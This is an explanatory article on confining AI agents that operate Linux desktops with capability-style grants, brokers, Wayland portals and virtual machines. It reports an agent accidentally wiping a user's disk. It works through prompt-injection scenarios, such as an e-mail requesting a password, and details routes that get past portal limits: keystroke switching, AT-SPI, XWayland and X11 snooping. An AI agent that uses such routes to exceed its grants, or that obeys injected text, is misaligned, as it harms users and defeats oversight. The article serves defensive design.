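# Capability-style grants for AI agents that operate graphical desktops

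## What power does a desktop agent have, and what would a capability change?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface. It reads the screen, or a structured description of it, and sends mouse and keyboard input. An agent on someone's own desktop can usually do everything that person can, so an agent asked to fill in one form can also open their mail, delete files and read whatever else is on display. Capability-style designs give the agent a set of narrow grants instead. A grant is a record that lets one agent perform one verb (an operation such as observe, set text or activate) on one resource (a window, a control inside it, a file, the clipboard) until the grant ends or someone withdraws it. A broker, a trusted program between the agent and the desktop, checks each request against the grants and refuses any they do not cover.

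The principles behind such designs are about half a century old and come from a time when many people shared one computer and did not all trust one another. The new part is applying them to a program that takes instructions in ordinary English and reads text from strangers while it works.

### Whose power the agent uses

A desktop agent works in a loop. A supporting program on the desktop, called the harness, takes a screenshot and sends it to an AI model with the user's instruction and a record of earlier steps. The model returns an action, such as a click at given coordinates or text to type. The harness carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches a step limit. OSWorld, a common test, runs a full desktop inside a virtual machine. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use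 Agents* (2026), the agent in OSWorld receives screenshots and optionally the accessibility tree (the structured description of windows and controls that applications publish for assistive software), and it can move the mouse, click, scroll, press keys and manage windows.

The harder OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of roughly 1.6 hours, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. In late November 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard kept by Steel, a company that tracks such results, was Anthropic's own run of Claude Fable 5.1 on modified tasks and grading. It scored 77.9% under partial scoring (the average share of checkpoints passed per task) and 41.7% under binary scoring, which credits only tasks finished in full. An agent that leaves more than half of its long tasks incomplete will also make mistakes along the way, and how much damage a mistake can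 do depends on what the agent has the power to do.

Those powers belong to the harness, not to the model, which only produces text. The harness normally has them because of the account it runs under. A desktop operating system tags each running program with the identity of the user who started it and uses that tag to decide most access requests. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, a blog post on the security of personal agents, observes that agents on a user's machine generally inherit the user's full privileges, which people rarely share even with other people they trust. The post also links to a Reddit report of a Google agent that wiped a user's entire disk by accident, with no attacker involved. A single report does not show how common such accidents are.

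The agent also inherits the user's logged-in sessions, which file permissions do not control. The mail program is already logged in to the mail server, and the browser to the bank. When the agent clicks Send, the mail program treats the click as the user's and sends the message from the user's account. So a harness that could not open any of the user's files could still use the user's mailbox, as long as it could see and click the mail window.

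In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection, two of which apply directly here. Least privilege means that every program and every user works with only the privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks authority for every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery. They warn that if a system saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, the authority may have changed since.

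Neither principle carries over easily. A phone app has a fixed purpose and a developer who can declare in advance which permissions it needs, whereas an agent has only the sentence the user just typed. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent told to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a service for managing software projects). Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but would keep it out of everything else in GitLab and the browser session. Nobody could have written this rule before the user stated the task. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the rule has to change, and by then the model's working context contains text that strangers wrote on the page.

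Complete mediation means checking every action. Steel gives an average of roughly 318 tool calls per task in OSWorld 2.0, far more than any person will approve one at a time, so a program has to do the checking. The model itself would be a poor choice for this. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a probabilistic monitor which denies unauthorised access 99% of the time still allows it 1% of the time, and an attacker can search for those failures. This is the argument for a broker outside the model with fixed rules. They also think it makes no sense to write those rules about clicks and keystrokes, since the meaning of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

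### Lists and capabilities

An access matrix records who may do what. It has a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object, and the cell M(s, o) contains the set of verbs that subject s may perform on object o. Most cells are empty, so real systems store columns or rows instead of the whole matrix. A column lists the subjects that may use one object and the verbs each may perform on it, and is called an access-control list. A row lists the objects that one subject may use. If each entry in the row is an unforgeable reference that both designates the object and carries the right to use it, the entries are capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a capability to a ticket, because presenting it is enough to prove that the holder may access the object named on it.

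The two slices contain the same information, but they lead to different ways of requesting access. Under an access-control list, the program supplies a name, such as a file path, and the system looks up on whose behalf the program is running and searches the list for that identity. This is called ambient authority, which a program has because of who runs it or where it runs, and exercises just by naming the target. With capabilities, the program must present a reference that both identifies the object and carries the right to use it.

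A click on a desktop is an extreme case of ambient authority because the agent specifies only a screen position, without even naming a target. The window at that position responds as if the user had clicked.

### Hardy's compiler

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy tells it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and presents it as nearly true.

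Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. Later the staff made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in the file (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in its own directory. That directory also contained (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing information. A user who had come across this name supplied it as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because of the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

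Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but users have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file kept growing, and it had fourteen boolean operators the last time Hardy wrote it down.

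His diagnosis is that the compiler drew authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. Write W(user) for the files that the user may write and W(licence) for those that the licence opens. While the compiler ran, the operating system tested every request against the union of the two sets:

| Source of authority | User's own output file | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who runs the compiler | write | none | none |
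| The home files licence | none | write | write |
| The compiler while running (union) | write | write | write |

A confused deputy, a term from the title of Hardy's paper, is a program that another party induces to misuse its legitimate power. The compiler should have checked debugging output against W(user) alone and statistics against W(licence) alone. Checking both against the intersection would have stopped the compiler from ever recording its statistics, because (SYSX)STAT lies outside W(user).

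With capabilities, the compiler holds a reference to the statistics file, and the user gives it a separate reference to the file for debugging output. The compiler writes each kind of output through the matching reference. The user has no capability for (SYSX)BILL, so they cannot pass one to the compiler.

Least privilege alone would not have solved Tymshare's problem. Narrowing the compiler's licence from the whole directory to (SYSX)STAT would have saved the billing information. But a user could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler, which has to be able to write that file, would have ruined the statistics. Hardy mentions this only in a parenthesis, but the argument depends on it. Reducing a program's authority limits the damage it can do when confused, but removing the confusion requires tying each use of authority to the party who supplied it.

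Hardy also reports that when some systems added capabilities to traditional mechanisms, the combined disadvantages outweighed the gains. He thinks capabilities must be the foundation of a system. A broker on an ordinary desktop is the kind of addition he distrusted, because the operating system underneath still decides access by user identity.

### An agent that reads strangers' text

An agent that reads mail is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose a message contains a request for a password from the user's password manager. The sender has no access to the password manager and supplies only a designation, in words. When the agent clicks, the user's account automatically supplies the permission. This is prompt injection, in which text or images in the material an agent reads lead it to follow someone other than its user.

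Developers try to train models to resist prompt injection. Google used adversarial training when it built computer use into its Gemini 3.5 Flash model, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. It also offered two optional safeguards, one that asks the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions and one that stops a task if it detects an injection. Google still recommended sandboxing, human oversight and strict access controls. Developers also cannot simply forbid agents to act on what they read. An agent asked to summarise a GitLab issue may find that the issue depends on another one and sensibly read that too. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, whether a new instruction is a useful adjustment or an injection depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task. Agents currently have no reliable way to establish where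 an instruction came from.

The analogy with Hardy's compiler is limited because the compiler's code was correct. It "intended", as Hardy puts it, to use one authority for statistics and the other for debugging output, but had no way to express this. With two capabilities, the same code would use each for its proper purpose every time. In a desktop agent, the model chooses at each step which of its powers to use and for what, and the text of an e-mail can influence the choice. An agent that properly holds a grant to read a spreadsheet and a grant to write a draft may still copy the wrong cell into the draft, by its own error or at a stranger's prompting. Capabilities limit what the agent can do but don't ensure that it chooses well within those limits. One of the real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues examine is a prompt injection against ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's browser agent.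 They classify it as a failure of information flow and of the human overseer, and do not list least privilege or complete mediation among the principles it violated.

### The spreadsheet and the e-mail

A desktop agent can have more power than its task requires. Suppose a user asks the agent to take one figure from an open spreadsheet and to draft, but not send, a reply to one e-mail. A password manager and a private chat are also open on the same desktop.

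| On the desktop | What the task needs | What an agent with the user's powers can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Observe one cell and the labels that identify it | Every cell, to read or change; the file itself, to overwrite or delete |
| E-mail | Observe one message; activate Reply; set the text of the draft | The whole mailbox; recipients and attachments; Send and Delete |
| Password manager | Nothing | Whatever it shows and, if unlocked, any entry it will reveal or copy |
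| Private chat | Nothing | Past conversations, and the power to post in the user's name |
| Rest of the session | Nothing, or the clipboard for a single copy | The user's files and the accounts open in the browser |

The right-hand column describes an agent whose harness can see the whole screen and send input anywhere. X11, Wayland and AT-SPI, the Linux interfaces for display and accessibility, differ in how freely they let a program do this.

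*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* uses the same example of an e-mail that the agent may draft but must not send, and argues that the best way to enforce the limit is to withhold the power to send instead of relying on the agent to behave. One of its proposals is to run each agent under its own user account. The agent then has its own row in the access matrix, and an administrator can leave most of the cells empty. This would protect the user's files, but it would not by itself stop the agent from sending the draft, because writing and sending both happen inside a mail program that is logged in as the user, and no file permission separates them. The post therefore also proposes that applications offer agents a separate interface with selected functions, behind a system-wide broker. This would allow drafting and block sending, but only in applications whose developers build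 such an interface.

If the e-mail contains the sentence about the password, an agent with the user's full powers can switch to the password manager, reveal the entry, type it into the reply and click Send, and the desktop attributes each step to the user. Under grants that match the middle column, the broker refuses the request to observe the password manager. It would also refuse the click on Send, if it can determine which control the click will reach. The e-mail can still influence the draft. It could contain a request for last year's figure in place of this year's, and if the agent may observe the cells containing both, the agent can put the wrong one into the reply without exceeding any grant. The user then has to notice the error before sending.

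## What do X11, AT-SPI and Wayland let a program see and do?

A broker can enforce a grant only if the agent cannot bypass the broker to reach the desktop. On Linux, whether the agent can do so depends mostly on what three interfaces let a connected program see and do. X11, from 1987, and its successor, Wayland, are display protocols, which define how applications put windows on the screen and receive input. A program connected to X11 can see and operate almost the whole desktop, while one connected only to Wayland can normally see and use just its own windows. AT-SPI, the interface through which screen readers and other assistive software read and operate applications, exposes the contents of most applications under either protocol.

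### X11 checks a program once, when it connects

Under X11, a central program called the X server controls the screen, the keyboard and the mouse. Applications connect to it as clients and send requests to create windows, draw in them and receive input events. The server keeps a record of every window and gives each one a numeric ID.

The X server checks a client's authority when the client connects. In the usual method, MIT-MAGIC-COOKIE-1, the client presents a secret called a cookie. O'Reilly's *Host Access and Security* describes this as per-user control and warns that the cookie travels unencrypted. On a single machine this matters little, because the cookie normally sits in a file that all of the user's programs can read. Some systems do not require the cookie. One participant in the discussion of a bug report by Mitchell (2014), *OpenSSH client config enables ForwardX11Trusted by default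 for all users*, points out that the default start-up script on Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Fedora tells the server to admit any local program running under the user's account. The server admits the agent's harness because of who runs it, which makes this ambient authority.

*Analysis of the X Protocol for Security Concerns* (Wiggins, 1996) examines what a hostile client could do with each of the protocol's roughly 120 requests after connecting. A client can act on another client's window by giving its ID, and it can guess IDs by trying numbers until a request succeeds. It can ask to receive the events meant for another window. It can also lay an invisible window over an application, collect the user's input there and pass copies on, so the application keeps working and the user notices nothing. A client can steal images without knowing the other window's ID. It opens a window with no background,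 which leaves whatever was already on the screen in place, and then reads those pixels back as its own window's contents.

Standard utilities can do all of this. Mitchell points to xwd, which can capture the full desktop, and xinput, which can print keystrokes the user types into other programs' windows.

Sending input is just as easy. Developers wrote XTEST, an optional extension to the X protocol, to test the X server without a person at the keyboard. According to Drake's *XTEST Extension Protocol*, the server processes XTEST's synthetic events as if they came from the corresponding device. A request contains the event type, a key or button number, an optional delay and, for pointer motion, a screen position. It has no field for choosing which window receives a click or keystroke, so the server delivers the event to whichever window would have received the real one.

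X11 therefore lets the agent in the spreadsheet and e-mail example do everything its task requires, but sets no limits on it. The agent can copy the image of the spreadsheet window, find the figure, click Reply and type the draft. The same requests let it copy the password manager's window, read the private chat, record what the user types and click Send. A broker cannot stop an agent that has its own connection to the server, so the broker has to hold the connection itself and run the agent where it cannot open one, for example under a separate user account whose connections the server refuses.

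### Two attempts to restrict X11

Wiggins's analysis contributed to an extension named SECURITY, whose authorisations behave like grants in some respects. *Security Extension Specification* (Wiggins, 1996) divides clients into trusted and untrusted. A trusted client asks the server to create an authorisation, and any program that connects with it receives its trust level, which is untrusted unless the creator specifies otherwise. By default, the authorisation expires after 60 seconds without a connection. A trusted client can also revoke it, and the server then kills every client that connected with it.

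The server applies several restrictions to an untrusted client:

- If the client names a trusted client's window in most requests, the server replies that no such window exists. The client can still list the windows on the screen and find their positions.
- If the client asks which keys are down while the user is typing into a trusted window, the server reports that none are.
- If the client tries to paste something that a trusted client has copied, it gets nothing.
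- If the client asks about an extension that the server considers insecure, the server denies having it.

This control is too coarse because the server stores one trust level per connection, whereas an access matrix has a cell for every pair of program and window. An untrusted agent could not read the spreadsheet or the e-mail if those programs were trusted. The user could start both programs as untrusted too, and leave the password manager and the chat trusted, but Wiggins's design does not protect untrusted clients from one another. The agent could then read both windows in full and send events to them, including a click on Send if the mail program accepts such synthetic events.

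Few people used the extension, and many of those who did met it through SSH, the standard tool for logging in to another machine, which can also display that machine's programs on the local screen. A 2004 message on the OpenSSH mailing list described the server's policy for untrusted clients as "fixed, but very coarse" and complained that toolkits and applications assumed every action would succeed. Red Hat made full trust the default in its SSH configuration, with the comment that "virtually no X11 client supports the untrusted mode correctly". When Mitchell argued in 2014 that the comment was out of date, it emerged in the discussion that Red Hat had built the X server in version 7 of its system without the extension. Red Hat closed the report in 2017 without changing the default. OpenSSH kept untrusted mode but added a time limit. According to a manual change by OpenSSH (2018), untrusted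 forwarding stops after twenty minutes unless the user sets another limit.

In more recent tests by Peter Hofmann, reported by OSNews, Firefox ran without trouble as an untrusted client under X11's SECURITY extension, but many other programs failed. Untrusted clients could use only two other extensions, so they lacked 3D acceleration, display scaling and correct keyboard layouts. Users also could not paste text copied in an untrusted client anywhere else. Hofmann called the SECURITY extension "somewhat useful".

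The X Access Control Extension (XACE) allows much finer control. *X Access Control Extension Specification* (Walsh, 2009) describes hooks, which are points in the server's code where it consults a security module. When a client looks up a window or another object, the hook passes the module, among other things, the client *c*, the resource *r* and an access mode *m*, such as reading the contents, drawing, changing attributes or destroying the object. The module allows the request or returns an error. This amounts to checking whether *m* is in the cell M(*c*, *r*) of the access matrix. The modes are close to the verbs of a grant.

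A module could use these XACE hooks to let the agent read only the spreadsheet and mail windows. It would have more trouble controlling access to the Reply and Send buttons, because modern toolkits usually draw all of an application's controls inside one window, and the server has no separate object for either button. Input is also hard to control, because an XTEST request does not name the window it will affect. Walsh wrote that the server's event-delivery code needed reworking before modules could control event delivery well for each client. For some extensions, the only control XACE offered was to block access altogether.

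XACE also relies on a separate module to decide what to allow, and an ordinary desktop installs none. According to *Security Ideas*, a note on the website of the X developer Keith Packard, the access checks "all turn into no-ops in the default environment". The note argues that working out how to apply the checks is harder than working out where to place them, because X uses one protocol both for ordinary applications and for programs that manage other programs' windows. It proposes restricting the ordinary applications and leaving the management programs unrestricted. A desktop agent operates other programs' windows, so it would need to be unrestricted too.

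### A window system built on capabilities

In *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System*, Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues (2004) designed a new window system instead of repairing X. EROS was a research operating system in which programs could use objects only through capabilities, and its window system applied the same rule to the screen. According to the paper, X11 inherited its openness from the Xerox Alto, an early personal computer whose designers assumed that applications would not be hostile to one another.

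In EROS, a program creates a window by invoking a capability called a Session. The display server does not check the program's identity. The program receives input only for windows it created through its own Session, and no operation lets it observe or affect other programs' windows.

A program that contains other applications, such as a graphical shell, gives each of them a second kind of capability, a SessionCreator, tied to an area inside its own window. The application verifies that the SessionCreator comes from the display server, then uses it to create its own Session. The shell never holds that Session, so it cannot read what the user types into the application, even though the application appears inside the shell's window.

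Copying and pasting required a deliberate exception to this isolation. When an X client requests the clipboard contents, the server cannot check whether the user authorised the request. The EROS server transfers data only after a user action that it can recognise. It detects keyboard shortcuts using a table of cut and paste keys. For mouse clicks, it cannot detect where the application has drawn its Paste command, so the application covers the command with an invisible window of a special type. The server shows a distinctive cursor over that window and accepts a click there as authorisation only if the cursor has been visible for a minimum time. A mail program could in principle mark its Send button in the same way, so that the server could identify the click that sends a message.

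The scheme treats a click as evidence of what a person wants. Small helper processes read the mouse and keyboard and post events to the display server, each through its own capability. An agent with one of these capabilities could produce clicks that the server would treat as the user's authorisation. This would improve on XTEST, because somebody would have to grant the power to send input as a separate capability, but the server could no longer tell whether the user wanted a paste.

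The whole implementation took less than 4,500 lines of code, against an initial target of 30,000 taken from Trusted X, an earlier hardened version of X. It was incomplete. A hostile client could exhaust the server's memory by opening windows, the check for system-wide rules on information flow approved everything, and a port of GTK, a widely used toolkit for building applications, was still in progress. Testing consisted of presentations and an informal trial in which a four-year-old drew a picture in a paint program. The project is good evidence that a capability-based display server can be small, but it provides little evidence of how well ordinary applications would run on one.

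### AT-SPI exposes what the controls mean

In *Securing X*, Packard lists disabling X's testing extensions, which let programs inject input, among the simple fixes, but adds that this breaks accessibility. Assistive software needs many of the powers an attacker would want, and on Linux it now gets most of them through AT-SPI.

AT-SPI runs on D-Bus, the message system through which Linux desktop programs call one another, but uses a separate bus reserved for accessibility. An application looks up the address of this bus on the ordinary session bus, connects and registers. A screen reader can then ask the application for its accessibility tree and call functions on any object in it. AT-SPI groups these functions into interfaces, and an object supports whichever ones suit it:

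| Interface | What a caller can do | Use in the mail program |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Read an object's name, role, state and children | Find the button named Reply |
| Component | Get its position and size; give it keyboard focus | Locate the draft |
| Text | Read its text and the position of the caret | Read the message |
| EditableText | Insert, replace or delete text | Write the draft |
| Action | Carry out what the control does | Activate Reply, or Send |

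A caller can also subscribe to events, such as changes of focus or text, and use them to follow what the user writes. AT-SPI comes closest, among the interfaces available to desktop agents on Linux, to the terms in which a grant would be written, because it represents controls such as Reply and Send as separate objects and has separate calls for observing, setting text and activating. X11 exposes only a window's pixels and lets a program click at a position.

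The AT-SPI bus does not, however, restrict which caller may use which interface on which object, because its main users are screen readers, which must work with every application. A blind person may switch to any application at any moment, whether a text editor, a password manager or a mail program. The screen reader then has to speak the window's title, the focused control and the text around the caret, and announce any dialogue that appears elsewhere. If it were limited to a list of approved applications, it could not read an unexpected window, even one asking the user to approve another application.

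Sandboxing systems limit access to AT-SPI, but only coarsely. Flatpak, which packages Linux applications and runs them with restricted access, filters each application's access to the accessibility bus. An application can publish its own tree and respond to queries about it, but it cannot explore the trees of other applications. This protects a password manager from a sandboxed game, but it also prevents a sandboxed agent from using AT-SPI to operate other applications. The user can lift this restriction only by opening the bus to the agent, which gives it access to every application on the bus.

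Common desktops still do not seem to have enforced per-client limits on AT-SPI in 2026. *Inside Linux computer-use* (Bonacci, June 2026) describes a Linux driver made by the company Cua, which carries out an agent's actions on the desktop. The driver finds controls by name and role through AT-SPI and tries to activate them that way before it falls back on XTEST. The post lists its requirements as an accessibility package, a reachable bus and, on some desktops, a setting that switches accessibility on. None of these is a permission for a particular application. This evidence is indirect, but a driver that depends on AT-SPI for almost everything would have to deal with per-client limits if common desktops enforced them.

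Bonacci also notes that Chrome and the many desktop applications built on the same code, including Slack and Visual Studio Code, do not build their full accessibility trees until they detect assistive software. The driver therefore sets the same session-wide flag that a screen reader sets, and applications that are already open respond by building their trees. As a side effect, the trees of other applications become available to any program that can reach the bus, even if the user wanted the agent to read only one window.

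In Newton, a project that the developer Matt Campbell began within GNOME, applications would send their accessibility trees to the compositor over Wayland, along with the picture of each window, instead of answering calls from any program on a shared bus. Screen readers would get the trees from the compositor. Sandboxed applications could then publish their trees without connecting to the accessibility bus, and the compositor could decide who receives them. It could also give an agent narrower access, though someone would still have to write the policy. Newton was a working prototype in 2024. In late 2026, the same driver still relied on AT-SPI on Linux, according to Cua's *Platform support* documentation.

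### Wayland gives a client only its own windows

Wayland has no separate X server. The compositor, the program that combines all windows into the displayed picture, also receives input from the devices and routes it. According to the project's documentation, Wayland (2012), a client draws into its own surface, a rectangle of pixels, and cannot access other clients' surfaces. It also has no information about where its surface is on the screen. When the user clicks, the compositor finds the surface under the pointer and sends the event to that surface's client, with coordinates measured from the corner of the surface.

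As in the EROS design, Wayland clients draw into memory that they share with the compositor, and some requests depend on a preceding user action. An X11 program can seize the pointer at any time, but a Wayland client can do so only by opening a pop-up such as a menu, and the request has to include the serial number of the input event that led to it. The compositor offers the clipboard's contents to the client that has keyboard focus.

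Connecting to a Wayland compositor still relies on ambient authority, since on most desktops any program the user runs can open a connection. Once connected, however, a Wayland client cannot refer to a window it did not create, whereas an X client can act on another client's window by giving its ID number. The core Wayland protocol also has no request for injecting input.

With Wayland's core protocol alone, the agent could neither see the spreadsheet nor click Reply in the e-mail. Screen sharing, remote support and screenshot tools have the same problem, so desktops have added approved ways for programs to capture the screen and send input.

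### Portals

The main way through is a portal, a desktop service through which a program asks the user for access it lacks. The ScreenCast portal handles screen capture in several steps:

1. The program opens a session with the portal and states which types of source it can use: a whole monitor, a single window, or a virtual monitor created for the purpose.
2. The portal shows a dialogue in which the user picks the actual monitor or window, or refuses.
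3. If the user agrees, the compositor sends the picture as a stream to PipeWire, a service that carries audio and video between programs.
4. The portal gives the program a file descriptor, an open connection to PipeWire through which it can reach only the streams that the user selected.

The file descriptor is close to a strict capability, because the program cannot forge it and needs nothing else to receive the streams. The user also chooses the window and authorises access in one step, so the program never supplies a name that could refer to something else.

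A program sends input through the RemoteDesktop portal. It requests one or more types of device (keyboard, pointer or touchscreen), and the user again decides in a dialogue. The program can then send events by calling the portal, or ask for a direct connection to the compositor through libei, a library for emulated input. With libei, the compositor can identify emulated events and the program that sent them, and it can suspend a device or disconnect the program. X11's XTEST offers no comparable control.

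In both portals, a program can ask to keep its permission beyond the current session, either until the program exits or until the user revokes it. The portal issues a restore token, which the program can present next time to get the same access without another dialogue. Each token works once, and the portal returns a new one when the next session starts. The token records what the user selected but not the reason, so an agent that got access to the mail window on Monday for one reply can get it again on Thursday for a different task. Tokens do not always prevent another prompt. Cua notes that a portal permission belongs to the running copy of the driver that received it, and that the user may see another prompt after a restart. Repeated prompts also make the user less attentive.

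Some of these permissions are already close to a grant for one verb on one resource, while others cover the whole session:

| Permission | Verb | Resource |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenCast, window | Observe pixels | One window that the user picked |
| ScreenCast, monitor | Observe pixels | Everything on that monitor, including windows that open later |
| RemoteDesktop, pointer | Move, click and scroll | Whatever the pointer can reach |
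| RemoteDesktop, keyboard | Press keys | Whichever window has the focus |
| Clipboard access within a RemoteDesktop session | Read and replace | Whatever any program copies |

The permission to observe one window is the closest match to a capability-style grant, but it cannot be limited to one cell of a spreadsheet, or to one message without the list beside it. The RemoteDesktop portal's input permissions distinguish between kinds of device, which matters little for safety. The portal has no permission to click only in the mail window, let alone only on its Reply button.

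This mismatch weakens the limit on what the agent can see. Suppose the user shares only the spreadsheet and the mail window with the agent, but also allows keyboard and pointer input. The agent receives no picture of the password manager, but it can press the keys that switch to it. If the password manager is unlocked and has a shortcut for copying the selected entry, the agent can copy a password, switch back and paste it into an email draft, where it can read it. The agent can't see the password manager while doing this and may fail, but neither portal would stop it.

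A broker could close this gap by holding the portal sessions itself, leaving the agent with none. The user would approve screen capture and input for the broker. The portals would still prevent other programs from getting the same access unnoticed.

### Compositors differ in what else they offer

A compositor can also provide access without portals, by implementing extra Wayland protocols for capturing the screen, creating a virtual keyboard or pointer, and managing the clipboard. Sway and other compositors built on the wlroots library offer such protocols to ordinary clients, so simple screenshot and automation tools work without a permission dialogue. On these desktops, an unsandboxed agent can regain much of the access it had under X11.

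The security-context protocol lets a compositor treat sandboxed programs differently. The sandboxing system creates a separate socket for an application and registers it with the compositor, along with the names of the sandbox and the application. Any program that connects through this socket carries those names as a label it cannot change. The compositor can then omit the capture and virtual-input protocols from those it announces to the program. The security-context protocol only identifies sandboxed programs. Each compositor's developers decide what to withhold from them, and programs outside a sandbox have no label.

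Cua's documentation shows how much desktops vary. The company lists a function as supported only if one of its tests has observed the effect in the application or the desktop. These are a vendor's tests of its own product, but they include many refusals. On GNOME, the driver needs a helper installed in the desktop shell to locate windows, and it sends input through the portal and libei. On KDE, the helper can only read, and the driver refuses to send raw input to a particular window. On niri, a smaller compositor with no protocol for capturing one window, the driver captures the whole output and crops it. It refuses when floating windows overlap, since the crop might contain part of the wrong window. The program receives the whole image before cropping it, so the limit depends on the program to apply it.

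On Hyprland, a Wayland compositor, an optional plugin from Cua lets an agent click and type in one window while the user works in another. It gives agents two extra seats, which in Wayland are groups of input devices with their own keyboard and pointer focus. Before each action, Cua's driver checks that the target is a native Wayland window belonging to the intended process. This ties input to a particular window, which the RemoteDesktop portal does not do. The plugin is still experimental, however. Applications built with Qt 6 accept background clicks but ignore keys, and Chrome and other Chromium-based applications respond only to the user's own seat. The plugin is also designed to keep the agent out of the user's way, and its check confirms only that an event will reach the window the agent chose. It does not require anyone to have granted the agent access to that window.

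### XWayland and AT-SPI reopen access

Many applications still use X11, and Wayland desktops run them through XWayland, an X server that starts on demand and displays its windows through the compositor. The compositor keeps X clients from reaching native Wayland windows, but the clients share one X server, which lets each read the others' windows.

Cua's driver takes advantage of this. Bonacci explained in June 2026 that on a Wayland desktop the driver connects to XWayland and treats the session as X11, and that it may not see applications that use Wayland directly. The company's later documentation still listed native Wayland support as off by default. The agent's view therefore depends on which protocol each application uses. If the spreadsheet uses Wayland and the private chat uses XWayland, the agent may be unable to read the cell it needs but able to copy the whole conversation. Most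 users don't know which of their applications use which protocol.

AT-SPI leaves a wider gap in Wayland's isolation, which covers pixels and input events. It exposes a program's text and buttons to other programs over D-Bus, without going through the compositor. Cua reports that an ordinary Wayland client cannot send raw input to a window that is hidden and out of focus, but that AT-SPI actions on such a window still work. An unsandboxed agent on a Wayland desktop could read the e-mail, write the reply and activate Send without asking a portal, as long as the mail program publishes those controls. It could also read the chat and whatever the password manager puts in its accessibility tree.

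So the portals restrict an agent only if it can't reach the desktop another way. The harness, or whatever part of it the agent can influence, must run without access to the accessibility bus, XWayland, or any capture or virtual-input protocols the compositor offers. It must also lack the privileges to create a virtual keyboard in the kernel, which the compositor would treat as real hardware. A broker outside the sandbox can keep those connections and use them on the agent's behalf. AT-SPI then helps the broker distinguish a Reply button from a Send button, which neither the X server nor a Wayland compositor can normally do.

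## What does a separate virtual machine bound?

Sandboxing an agent on the user's own desktop requires closing every connection that bypasses the broker, and missing one can defeat the sandbox. A cruder method is to give the agent a separate desktop inside a virtual machine. A hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines, gives each one some memory and processor time and a virtual disk, screen and network card. The operating system installed in the virtual machine, called the guest, runs its own kernel, the core program that controls hardware and enforces access rules.

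An agent in the guest connects to the guest's display server, accessibility bus and clipboard. If the guest runs X11, the agent can capture and type into any window, but all of these windows belong to programs in the guest. In the access matrix, the virtual machine empties the cell M(agent, o) for every object o that the guest cannot reach. It does not change the cells for objects that the guest can reach, and on an ordinary desktop those cells allow nearly everything.

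G is usually larger than the virtual disk, because people deliberately open holes in the boundary to get work done. A shared folder makes part of the real computer's disk appear in the guest, and if the guest is allowed to write there, a file the agent deletes is also deleted from the real disk. A shared clipboard passes on whatever the user copies, including passwords. A network connection may lead to other devices in the home or office as well as to the internet. Signed-in accounts are the easiest hole to overlook. When the user signs in to webmail inside the guest, the browser stores a token that the mail server accepts as proof of identity. The mailbox is on the server, where the hypervisor cannot protect it.

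### Containers and private sessions share the user's kernel

A container separates programs by having the host's kernel give each group its own view of files, running processes and the network. Containers start faster than virtual machines and use less memory, but a flaw in the shared kernel can let a program escape its container.

A container does not necessarily isolate the display. Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) point out in *TClone* that if the applications in a container draw through the host's X11 or Wayland server, their windows, input and clipboard contents remain on the host. With X11, an agent in such a container could still capture the user's other windows. To isolate the display, the display server has to run inside the container too.

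A private compositor session isolates only the display and the services around it. *kwin-mcp*, an open-source tool for the KDE desktop, starts a separate message bus and a virtual copy of KDE's compositor, then sends the agent's input only to that compositor. It needs no portal dialogue, because it controls the compositor. None of the isolation layers listed covers files or the network, although the developer calls the sessions "completely isolated". Unless something else restricts them, applications in the session run with the user's file access. A file manager could delete the user's documents, and a mail program would probably open the user's mailbox. The isolation is enough for the tool's original purpose, which was to test a KDE application without disturbing the real desktop.

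| | Virtual machine | Container with its own display server | Private compositor session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Its own | The host's | The host's |
| Windows, input, clipboard | Its own | Its own | Its own |
| Files | Its own disk, plus shared folders | Its own view, plus shared folders | The user's |
| Network | A virtual card | Usually its own view | The user's |

### The same task in two machines

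Suppose the user gives the spreadsheet and e-mail task to an agent in an empty virtual machine. The agent can't reach the spreadsheet or the message, so the user copies both into the machine. The agent finds the figure and writes the reply in a text file. The user then pastes the reply into the real mail program and sends it.

If the agent ruins the spreadsheet, the original survives. If the e-mail contains a request for a password, the agent has no password manager to open. The agent can still put the wrong figure in the reply and, if the machine has a network connection, upload the spreadsheet to a stranger's website. The arrangement is fairly safe only because the user has done the parts of the job that need access to the mailbox.

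Now suppose the user signs in to the mail account inside the machine. The agent can find the message, click Reply and save a draft where the user expects it. It can also click Send, delete old messages or add a rule that forwards all future mail. It could request password-reset links from other websites, read them in the mailbox and take over accounts that the user never opened in that machine.

| What the agent can do | User's own desktop | Empty machine with copies | Machine with mail signed in |
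|---|---|---|---|
| Find the figure | Yes | Yes, in the copy | Yes, in the copy |
| Save a draft in the mailbox | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send and delete mail | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overwrite the original spreadsheet | Yes | No | No |
| Open the password manager or the chat | Yes | No | No |

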